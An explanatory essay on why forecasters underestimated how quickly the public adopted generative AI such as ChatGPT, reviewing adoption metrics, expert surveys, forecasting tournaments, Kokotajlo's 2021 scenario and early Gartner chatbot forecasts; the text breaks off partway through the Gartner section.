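# Why forecasters missed the speed of public adoption of generative AI

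## What a forecast of adoption has to get right

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or sound on request. The best known is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on the web on 30 November 2022. More than a million people signed up in the first five days, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Fortune, 2022). By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's adults (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025).

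The speed is puzzling because the underlying technology was not new. Outside developers had been working with earlier models of the same family since June 2020, almost two and a half years before the launch. But even someone who used them every day and knew exactly what they could do would not have learned from that how many people would want a chat version.

### What the public could use before ChatGPT

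A language model takes in a string of words and gives a probability for each word that might come next. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the string and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. Chatterji and colleagues explain that at this stage the model only predicts the next word and has rather narrow uses. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want, such as answering a question instead of continuing it.

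OpenAI opened its GPT-3 models to outsiders on 11 June 2020 in a private beta, for which companies and researchers had to request access. They used the models through a programming interface, which lets one computer program send requests to another and get replies. OpenAI (2020) called it a "text in, text out" interface. To get a particular task done, a user would type a few worked examples, such as three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth sentence without one, and the model would continue the pattern. OpenAI also reviewed applications before they went live. It regarded open-ended ones, where people could generate any text from any prompt, as especially prone to misuse, and a general chat window is among the most open-ended applications.

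Most people who encountered GPT-3 did so through another company's product. More than 300 applications were using the model by March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). On 18 November 2021, the company dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries. OpenAI (2021) also pointed newcomers to an improved Playground, a web page for trying out prompts without code. Mass adoption still didn't come for another year, so the waiting list can't be the whole explanation.

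In April 2022, OpenAI gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to DALL·E 2, its system for making images from written descriptions, and in July it began a paid beta (OpenAI, 2022). In September the company opened it to everyone and reported 1.5 million users (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). By 3 November the number had passed 3 million, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). A forecaster working that month therefore had one recent example of a generative product going from a closed preview to millions of users in about seven months.

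ChatGPT came four weeks later, as a free "research preview" meant to collect feedback. OpenAI (2022) had fine-tuned it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and adjusted the chatbot towards replies that the second model scored highly. It had already used these methods on InstructGPT, a sibling model built to follow single instructions, and developers could use models of that kind through the programming interface. ChatGPT added a somewhat newer base model, training on dialogue, and a free web page with a text box.

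### What counts as adoption

Adoption means people or firms using a technology, but a forecast of adoption is of little use unless it defines "using". The loosest measure is whether someone has ever tried the technology. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of internet browsing on home computers, permanently counts a household as an adopter after its first recorded visit to the ChatGPT site. This is sensible because a household that disappears from the data may only have switched to the phone app or a rival, but it also means that measured adoption can never fall. The study measures intensity of use separately, in seconds spent on the site.

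Asking people whether they used generative AI in the past week gives a lower number than asking whether they have ever used it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports that, of 5,512 Korean workers surveyed in the early summer of 2025, 51.8% had used generative AI for work at some time and 37.4% had done so in the week before the survey.

The fullest series for the United States comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They ask in the present tense, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and let respondents decide whether a single attempt months earlier counts. In the second quarter of 2026, 61.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI at work or elsewhere, according to their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Among employed adults, 45.2% used it for their job, according to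 the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. 39.2% had done so in the past week, and generative AI assisted in 6.3% of all work hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

The highest figure is about ten times the lowest, within the same survey and quarter. Part of the gap arises because 61.8% is a share of all adults, while 6.3% is a share of workers' hours. Among workers alone, the gap is about sevenfold.

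In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate hours of use by asking people on how many workdays they used generative AI and roughly how long they used it on those days, with answers given as ranges. They then take the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals those answers allow. A person who works 40 hours over five days and uses a chatbot every workday for between 15 minutes and an hour would have a total between 1.25 and 5 hours, with a midpoint of a little over 3. Generative AI would therefore have assisted about 8% of this person's hours, although any headcount would include them as a full adopter.

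Makers of products usually publish neither of these things. OpenAI reports weekly active users, meaning accounts or people that use the product at least once in a week. When people use a product only now and then, the count depends heavily on the length of the window. If a hundred people each open an app in just one week of a four-week month, spread evenly, it has 25 weekly users and 100 monthly ones. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* suggests that something similar may be true of ChatGPT, though that is an inference from outside the company. Usage data can also leave out some users. The data that Chatterji and colleagues analyse cover the consumer plans but not the business and education ones, so they miss a good deal of office use.

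The differences are even larger for firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three surveys from late 2025, which found that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work, and about 78% of the workforce had an employer that had adopted AI. All three figures can be true because most firms are tiny and most workers are employed by larger ones. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and provide 56.2% of employment. If all of these firms adopted AI and no others did, the adoption rate would be under 1% as a share of firms and about 56% as a share of employment.

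Changing the wording of a survey question can raise measured adoption by nearly as much as a year or two of growth. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) points out that when the bureau changed this to "any of its business functions", the measured rate rose at once from about 10% to 17%. A 2021 forecast that half of American workers would be using generative AI by 2026 would have been nearly right by the survey question about jobs, but too high by a factor of eight as a forecast of the share of working time spent using it.

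### Users as a product of five factors

A count of users breaks down into parts:

**active users = population × share who have heard of it × share with easy access × share who try it × share who keep using it**

Each share applies only to the people who got through the step before. For example, the third factor is the share with easy access among those who have heard of the product. This makes the equation true by definition. It predicts nothing by itself, but a forecaster who uses it has to say where the users will come from. The survey by Bick and colleagues starts with a similar screening step. In late 2024, 74.5% of respondents had heard of generative AI, and the others skipped all further questions.

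Attention mostly affects the second factor. It also affects the fourth, because people are more willing to try what their friends are talking about. Packaging, the work of turning a model into a product, determines access through the price, the waiting list, the countries served and whether users have to write code. It also affects how many people try the product and how many keep using it. What the model can do matters most for the last factor, since people come back to a tool that helps them. It matters somewhat for the others, because a startling result makes people want to try the tool and tell others about it.

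In a hypothetical market of one billion adults, a forecaster is assessing a new AI product. She correctly judges what it can do and, from that, how many of the people who try it will keep using it, which is one in five. But she expects the company to sell it to developers through a programming interface, with coverage in the trade press. The company instead releases it as a free web page, and the general press covers it.

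| Factor (all numbers invented) | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 |
| Have heard of it | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Of those, have easy access | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Of those, try it | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Of those, keep using it | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Active users | 400,000 | 20 million | 50 |

Her forecast is too low by a factor of 50, although none of her guesses is off by more than a factor of five. The errors multiply, so a few moderate ones in the same direction produce a very large one. Suppose a colleague had a much lower opinion of the model and expected only one in ten people who tried it to keep using it, but foresaw the free web page and the publicity. The colleague would have forecast 10 million users and been wrong by a factor of two. That forecast would have been 25 times closer than hers, even though the colleague judged the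 model's ability less accurately.

Her mistake is a diffusion error, a wrong forecast of how fast people take up a system of given ability. Her colleague's is a capability error, a wrong forecast of what AI systems would be able to do by a certain date. The two are easy to tell apart in the table only because every row is filled in. Someone who sees just the last line, 400,000 against 20 million, can't tell which error produced it, and most published forecasts contain only that line. Errors can also cancel, so a forecaster who expected far too much fame and far too little access can still look accurate.

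Real cases are messier than this one because the factors affect each other over time. People who try a product post what it did, others see the posts, and the share who have heard of it rises. Within ten days of ChatGPT's launch, Fortune was describing social media as abuzz with it. Five separate guesses will miss this loop, even if each is reasonable. The loop determines how quickly adoption grows, which is most of what a dated forecast has to predict.

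Fine-tuning is also hard to classify. Training a model on dialogue changes what a user gets out of it, so one could fairly call it a gain in ability. Here it counts as packaging, because it used the same methods and much the same underlying model that developers already had. Given the same facts, anyone who calls it ability will attribute more of the ChatGPT surprise to errors about capability and less to errors about diffusion.

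### Wrong answers and unasked questions

Suppose that in 2021 somebody asks a forecaster how many people will use an AI chatbot every week by the end of 2023, and the forecaster answers "two million". Once the actual count is known, anyone can work out how far off the forecast was. If nobody had asked, there would be no forecast to score, and it would be a mistake to treat the silence as a forecast of roughly zero.

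The lack of questions about mass use of a chatbot in surveys and forecasting tournaments is some evidence of what the question writers found worth asking, but very weak evidence of the number they would have forecast. They may have thought mass use unlikely, but they may equally have cared more about when machines would match human researchers and left sales figures to others.

Forecasts about a similar but different product can also be misjudged. A low forecast from 2021 for the use of GPT-3 concerned a product with a waiting list and an approval process, and it may have been a good forecast for that product. Treating it as a low forecast for ChatGPT changes the question after the outcome is known.

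Wrong answers and missing questions also need different remedies. A wrong answer usually comes from a poor base rate (how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases) or a poor reason for departing from one, and forecasters can improve at both with practice and feedback. Practice at answering doesn't help with a question that isn't on the list. To add that question, somebody has to imagine the product, in this case a free web page, before it exists.

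Hindsight makes the forecasters' misses look worse than they were. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to judge it more predictable than it seemed beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A forecaster who in 2021 gave a 5% chance to an AI product reaching a hundred million users within a year now looks foolish. But if she gave 5% to each of twenty such products and one of them made it, her forecasts were about right. The distortion is probably stronger for questions that nobody asked. Forecasters could have asked thousands of questions about AI in 2021, and the one about chatbot users now seems an obvious omission. Nobody keeps a list of the launches that attracted few users, where failing to ask did no harm.

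## Surveys and tournaments before ChatGPT: how wrong were forecasts of ability?

In the months before ChatGPT came out, two groups of well-informed people forecast what AI would be able to do, and both underestimated it. AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers from June to August 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament from June to October. For adoption, it matters which AI systems they underestimated, because the model behind ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, before either exercise began.

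### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By Williams's count, 89 were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and 80 were experts. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams, discussed their differences and wrote up the best arguments for higher and lower numbers. According to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022 and could earn prizes for good written reasoning as well as rewards for accuracy. Hadshar explains in a companion post that, for dates after 2030, participants earned rewards for predicting the others' forecasts.

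By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI tests.

| Test | What it consists of | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from American high-school mathematics contests, with no answers to choose from | 21.4% | 9.3% |
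| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold-medal result in the world contest for school pupils, which AI systems reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Things with a 9% chance do happen, so the four results have to be judged together. If they were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' numbers a chance of about 1 in 500. But they aren't independent, because a better language model improves the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY at once, and much of what helps with MATH also helps with the Olympiad. At the other extreme, if the four results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all of them would be that of the least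 likely one, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters clearly missed, but their four misses in the table probably reflect one large misjudgement about language models.

The experts came closer on AI, though perhaps not because they knew more about it. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may have expected fast progress in every field, which would make their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The group of AI experts was also small, and Hadshar counts nine who forecast the date of advanced AI and five who answered another question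 about human-level systems. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so those who remained may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than individuals did, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

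The 38 questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Many were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, and a no-change forecast does well on such questions almost by construction. Its success there doesn't show that forecasters of AI should just have extended the trend line, because AI test scores can change quickly. The best published score on MATH rose from about 7% in January 2021 to 50% in June 2022, so a no-change forecast over that period would have been off by about 43 percentage points.

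*Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander, cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts. The site's forecasts beat a formula based on how often similar events had happened before, by 1.25 points on all questions but by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

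### One paper, one day before the deadline

A smaller contest from 2021 shows how much such results can depend on timing. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had superforecasters at the company Hypermind predict the best scores AI models would reach on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks by June 2022. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* reports that they expected 57% on MMLU, but the result was 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%.

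That 50% came from a single paper, which appeared on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the same paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If the paper had come out two days later, the forecast of 13% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The forecasters also predicted 52% by 2025, which surprised Steinhardt because it seemed far too high. The actual score came close to that level three years early.

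Steinhardt forecast again in mid-2022, for July 2023. The actual MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had put 41% of his probability below it, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Both are close to the middle, so at least one researcher had a realistic view of where these scores were going several months before ChatGPT's launch.

### What researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

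The AI Impacts surveys are closer than test scores to what people do with a chatbot, because they include tasks such as writing a school essay. For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded in May and June 2016. Each predicted when AI would be able to do a random selection of tasks from a list of 32, and every task received at least 24 answers.

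The survey's forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a set number of years. Although the two forms are logically equivalent, the median respondent expected 16 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years under one form and 28 under the other (Grace 2017). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues averaged the two sets of forecasts.

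AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the exercise with almost the same questions. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses (17%) between 12 June and 3 August 2022. The table gives the forecasts for the tasks closest to everyday chatbot use, with the dates when, in Alexander's judgement, an AI system first managed them.

| Task | 2016 forecast, respondents name the year | 2016 forecast, both question forms averaged | 2022 forecast | First achieved |
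|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2023 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite correct answer well | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
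| Handle phone banking as well as human staff | 2022 | 2024 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

According to Alexander, ChatGPT could do the three question-answering tasks and two others. The 2022 respondents had expected those five tasks to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed.

The miss was even larger under the survey's own definition, which counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year. If OpenAI had a system that did these things in November 2022, then they had been feasible since late 2021, before respondents answered in the summer of 2022, and the right answer was zero years. Respondents also expected it to take until 2027 for a poker program to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker, although Alexander dates that achievement to 2019.

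### Did the 2016 experts do well?

Alexander calls the 2016 group's accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, they expected six tasks too early and six too late. The outcome fell outside the range they were 90% sure of in only one case, a program that beats the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Planned Obsolescence also judges the group reasonably well calibrated.

Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gives the experts a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The experts would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything correspondingly sooner. This suggests they had the overall speed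 about right. Their forecasts implied that about nine of the 32 tasks would be achieved by February 2023, and Rethink Priorities judged that ten had been.

The experts were much worse at predicting which nine. A forecaster who expected nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved but had no idea which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22, almost the same as the experts. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because the scoring method rounds their probabilities down. Still, progress in games and robotics was slower than they expected, and progress in language and programming was faster. These errors cancel in an overall score, but overestimating progress on folding laundry doesn't make up for underestimating progress in language when the aim is to foresee a chatbot.

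Alexander singles out the essay forecast as exactly right, but its accuracy depends on which form of the question one uses. Respondents who named a year said 2023, but the average over both forms is 2026. It was also unclear in early 2023 whether AI had met the standard. Rethink Priorities counted it as not yet met, and a history teacher who marked a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution gave it 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high grade. The person who scored the forecasts thought, in a later comment, that OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, did meet the standard.

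Alexander's stronger evidence against the 2022 respondents is that eight of the 32 tasks happened so early that the respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. If the group were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 should ever happen that early. Eight is too many, even allowing for the fact that several came from the same advance in language models. Alexander also argues that nine tasks, including these eight, happened earlier than the respondents expected and none happened later. This is weaker evidence because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest date they gave for any task was 2024, so no task could yet have been late.

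The same kind of people, asked the same questions, did much worse six years later. Alexander suggests that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever the current date. If a task is achieved in 2023, someone who answered "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022 will have been wrong by about one year the first time and five the second. A group that always answered this way would have given dates six years later in the second survey. The median task's date moved only three years later, so some updating did take place. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey from late 2019, also found that researchers had moved several near-term dates earlier, though AI Impacts warns that many of its questions differ too much for direct comparison.

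If Alexander is right, the 2016 experts were partly lucky, so their good score is weak evidence that researchers could foresee a chatbot's abilities. The 2022 errors are better evidence about the months before ChatGPT's launch, and they are large for the tasks that a chatbot performs.

### What nobody asked

Both AI Impacts surveys deliberately set aside whether people would use AI. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". It repeated this instruction in the questions about when machines could take over particular jobs. For the 32 tasks, respondents also had to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to build the system.

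This is good survey design because it separates errors about ability from errors about diffusion, but it also means the dates aren't supposed to include any forecast of adoption. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and used the same instruction. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two sound nearly the same. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway when asked about occupations, and expected it to lag ability by decades. But the gap has several other possible explanations, and it concerns the automation of all work, which is very different from members of the public signing up for a free website.

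The 2022 questionnaire has no questions about users, revenue or public attention. A few tasks relate to popularity, such as producing a song good enough to reach the American Top 40 or a novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, but they use the charts as a measure of quality. One question is about how much less progress AI would have made with half the research funding, but none is about what anyone would pay for the results.

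The tournament's organisers asked about a wider range of topics. Published accounts describe questions about when advanced AI would arrive, how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, American spending on computer research, the share of American GDP from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who would be working or looking for work. Other questions covered public attitudes, such as how many Americans would call themselves happy and when most would decline to have children out of worry about the future. None of the questions described asked how many people would use an AI product, what it would earn, or how much attention AI would get. The accounts describe only some of the 172 questions, so this omission is less certain than the one in the AI Impacts survey, whose full questionnaire is public.

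The software share of GDP would have been a poor measure of adoption, because it covers all software and a chatbot that people use for free adds almost nothing to it. A forecast of the most expensive AI training run is perhaps a better clue to commercial expectations, because companies spend more on models when they expect more customers. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups in the tournament expected the most expensive run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Those forecasts are equally consistent with low expectations of demand and with a belief that larger models would stop improving.

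So these exercises produced no structured forecasts of when a chatbot would reach a million users, whether a laboratory would release one for free, what share of workers would use AI each week, or how many people would see AI as a national problem. People who wrote free-form scenarios, such as the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in 2021, could choose their own subjects.

### What an error about ability can explain

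The tournament's misses can explain very little about ChatGPT's first months. They concern what later systems achieved, up to an Olympiad result in July 2025, and the launch model's appeal in December 2022 didn't depend on that. They are more relevant to later growth, since people who used chatbots in 2024 and 2025 were using the better models that the tournament's participants had thought unlikely.

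The 2022 survey is more relevant, because its respondents misjudged tasks that the launch model could do. A forecaster who shared their view would have expected a chatbot to give poor answers and most visitors to leave. That error lowers the forecaster's estimate of the share of visitors who keep using the chatbot, which is one of the five factors multiplied together. Because a share can't exceed 100%, someone who expected one visitor in ten to stay could have underestimated it by at most a factor of ten.

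The first number that surprised people was ChatGPT's million sign-ups in five days, which included people who never came back. A low opinion of the model could have reduced a forecast of sign-ups only indirectly, through weaker word of mouth. That effect may well have been large, but to estimate it a forecaster would also have needed a view about how people share things online.

Steinhardt's mid-2022 forecasts of test scores held up well, but nobody could have used them to predict whether a thousand people or a million would be talking to a chatbot by Christmas.

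Errors about ability may have mattered more at an earlier stage, when people decided which questions to ask, but while this is plausible, there is little evidence for it. An organiser who thought AI was five or ten years away from answering open-ended questions well had little reason to ask how many people would use a chatbot in 2023. But AI Impacts kept its 2022 questions almost identical to those of 2016 to compare the answers, and the tournament's organisers were mainly interested in risks to humanity. Both would probably have left out a question about chatbot use even if they had known exactly what OpenAI's newest model could do.

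## Scenarios and market forecasts before ChatGPT: what was said about use and attention?

Before November 2022, hardly anyone wrote forecasts of how many people would use AI chatbots or how much attention the chatbots would attract. The most detailed attempt is a story that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, when he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Market analysts and investors also forecast use, often with more exact numbers, but they mostly counted companies, employees and dollars, and said little about people using chatbots at home by choice.

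### Kokotajlo's story, year by year

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on up to 2026. He called the result the most plausible detailed path he could come up with, and he expected reality to depart from it quickly. At several points he kept something he found implausible because he couldn't think of anything better. A wrong detail is therefore weaker evidence against him than a wrong answer in a tournament would be. But because each year built on the last, he had to address subjects that the tournament's organisers seem never to have raised, such as whether anyone in 2023 was using the chatbots he had put into 2022.

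In Kokotajlo's version of 2022, AI companies fine-tune their models into chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic. Intellectuals consider them shallow, and they have few important uses, but people pay for them because they enjoy it. This is a harsh but recognisable description of what the first ChatGPT could do. Elsewhere he was too optimistic about ability. In his story, GPT-3 is already obsolete, and four big laboratories have giant models trained on images and video as well as text. He later said he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. He was right that the public would take to a chatbot but wrong to expect them to pay for it, since the one that took off was free. On attention, he wrote only that the hype was building, which is true of many technologies in any year.

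The day after posting the story, he added figures he had just come across. Chatbots in China already had 10 million active users and brought in $420 million a year. The world market was about $2 billion a year, with a projected growth rate of around 30%, and he predicted it would grow faster.

Anyone could have made a crude extrapolation from these figures in 2021. At the Chinese rate of $42 per user, $2 billion implies about 48 million users, which would grow to roughly 180 million by 2026 at 30% a year. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, so the extrapolation is too low by at least a factor of four. It is also unreliable, because much of the world market was probably software that companies bought for their call centres, and the people who chat with that software pay nothing. Still, a forecaster could have predicted more than 100 million users without foreseeing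 any breakthrough.

Kokotajlo did best on attention in his chapter on 2023. He predicted "insane" hype, with everyone talking about whether the models had common sense and investors pouring money into new apps, most of which didn't work yet. *Generative AI's Act Two*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in September 2023, described much the same scene, with excitement that had turned into "borderline hysteria", a frenzy of fundraising, and products that fell far short of expectations.

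He also expected revenue in 2023 to be high enough to pay back the cost of training the models, which he put at hundreds of millions of dollars, within a year or so. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, according to *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). His revenue forecast was good, but it implied very little about the number of users, because a niche product could have made it come true. At a hypothetical price of $20 a month, two million subscribers would bring in $480 million a year.

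His worst forecast about use was for 2024, when he expected the hype to begin fading and growth to slow, with chatbots' fans "mostly captured already." One reason he gave was a stereotype of the chatbot user as a naive basement-dweller whose only friend is a chatbot. ChatGPT's use was still growing in 2024, and it later reached 700 million weekly users.

Kokotajlo's forecast of a plateau looked rather good for a while. In September 2023, Sequoia Capital saw demand levelling off for many applications. Only 14% of the median generative AI app's monthly users opened it on a given day, compared with 60% to 65% for some of the best consumer companies.

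His forecast of a plateau was only partly an error about diffusion. In the story, chatbots and useful assistants are separate products until around 2024, and assistants don't work well enough for serious tasks until 2026. His chatbots of 2024 therefore had little to offer people who didn't want to chat for fun, and the supply of people who do can easily run out. Given what he believed about ability, a plateau was a sensible guess. His error about diffusion was to underestimate how many everyday uses people would find for an erratic chatbot long before it became a reliable assistant.

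Kokotajlo's chapter on 2025 centres on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another. In the story, AIs learn to play it as well as human experts, and a million gamers rush to a website to play with them. In reality, an AI called Cicero had already reached a high level in 2022, though Kokotajlo recalls that it did so only when the other players didn't know it was an AI. The rush of a million gamers never happened. He was much more accurate about the technology, predicting that companies would lose interest in making models bigger and instead have them work for longer before answering. He gave no figure for the use of ordinary chatbots in 2025.

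By 2026 in the story, AI assistants finally do serious paid work, the hype is growing again, and the stock market is "going crazy", although growth in the world economy hasn't accelerated. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, which is the closest the story comes to forecasting how many people would use generative AI. They mostly want help with things like a cover letter, but many also come to treat the chatbot as a friend.

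Kokotajlo told Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026 that he had, if anything, slightly underestimated how far AI would spread, because the number of people who talk to chatbots was "already billions". A total of somewhat more than a billion fits the public counts better. To reach even two billion, ChatGPT's weekly users would have had to nearly triple in about a year, or other chatbots would have had to attract well over a billion people who didn't use ChatGPT. Adding up the companies' own counts doesn't settle the matter, because a person who uses two chatbots appears in both. Including everyone who sees an AI-written answer above their search results could bring the total to billions, but those people aren't regularly talking to a chatbot. His forecast of "hundreds of millions" was about right for 2025 and somewhat low for 2026.

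### How good was the story?

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the fullest outside scoring of the scenario. It grades 35 claims selected from the scenario's chapters on 2022 to 2024, giving each 0 points if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. It also rates each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search.

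The yearly rows add up to 19 claims right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong, although the printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low. The share of claims that were fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The evaluation gives an average score of 1.43 out of 2, but the yearly rows imply about 1.34. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 in an earlier exercise of this kind, but his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

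These averages are a poor guide to adoption, because they give "the hype is building" the same weight as an estimate of the computing power behind the largest model. The individual judgements are more useful. The grader was most impressed by the claims about revenue, model size and computing power. The claims about a captured user base and an end to the chip shortage seemed furthest off. The grader's general impression was that Kokotajlo did better on technical matters than on AI's effects on society, and that he was too cautious about what AI would be able to do. Collier, however, counts the claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 as a miss, while the evaluation lists it among the best.

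Scott Alexander judged Kokotajlo's first scenario more generously. "He got it all right", he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but listed exceptions: the United States restricted chip exports to China earlier than in the scenario, AI mastered Diplomacy earlier, and the predicted wave of AI propaganda failed to appear. He did not list the captured user base among them. Alexander was hardly a neutral judge, since he had helped Kokotajlo write and publicise a new scenario, *AI 2027*, which the article introduces. He also wrote that at the time of the first scenario, nobody except researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 million Chinese users in Kokotajlo's own note. The forecast seems less remarkable given that chatbots already had a market.

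Kokotajlo says he made his predictions by asking what the obvious next step would be with existing technology. A model that predicts text can be trained into a chatbot, and a chatbot can be trained to write notes to itself that help it reach a better answer. He thinks he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He also says writing a story led him to questions he wouldn't otherwise have asked, such as how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings.

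He had probably written the best public forecast of chatbot use, but his confidence in the chatbot part wavered. In a review written soon after ChatGPT's launch, when he was working at OpenAI, he said that a month earlier, before the launch, he had felt "mildly bad" about having made chatbots so central to the forecast. He added that ChatGPT's reception had put things basically back on trend.

### What analysts expected of companies

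Gartner, an American business research and advisory firm, had been forecasting the spread of chatbots for years, and some of its numbers were high. In August 2018, Gartner (2018) reported that fewer than 4% of organisations had a chatbot or another conversational interface, while 38% planned to get one. Around that time, ITPro's *Gartner* reported the firm's forecast that 25% of customer service operations would use chatbots by 2020.

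In January 2019, Gartner predicted that a quarter of employees' interactions with software would be by voice by 2023, up from under 3% (Gartner, 2019). In the same release, which the trade site Insurance-Canada.ca reprinted as *Gartner Predicts 25 Percent of Digital Workers Will Use Virtual Employee Assistants*, it predicted that a quarter of digital workers would use virtual assistants every day by 2021. Six months later, Gartner made a much higher forecast, that 70% of white-collar workers would interact with conversational platforms daily by 2022 (Goasduff, 2019, *Chatbots Will Appeal to Modern Workers*).

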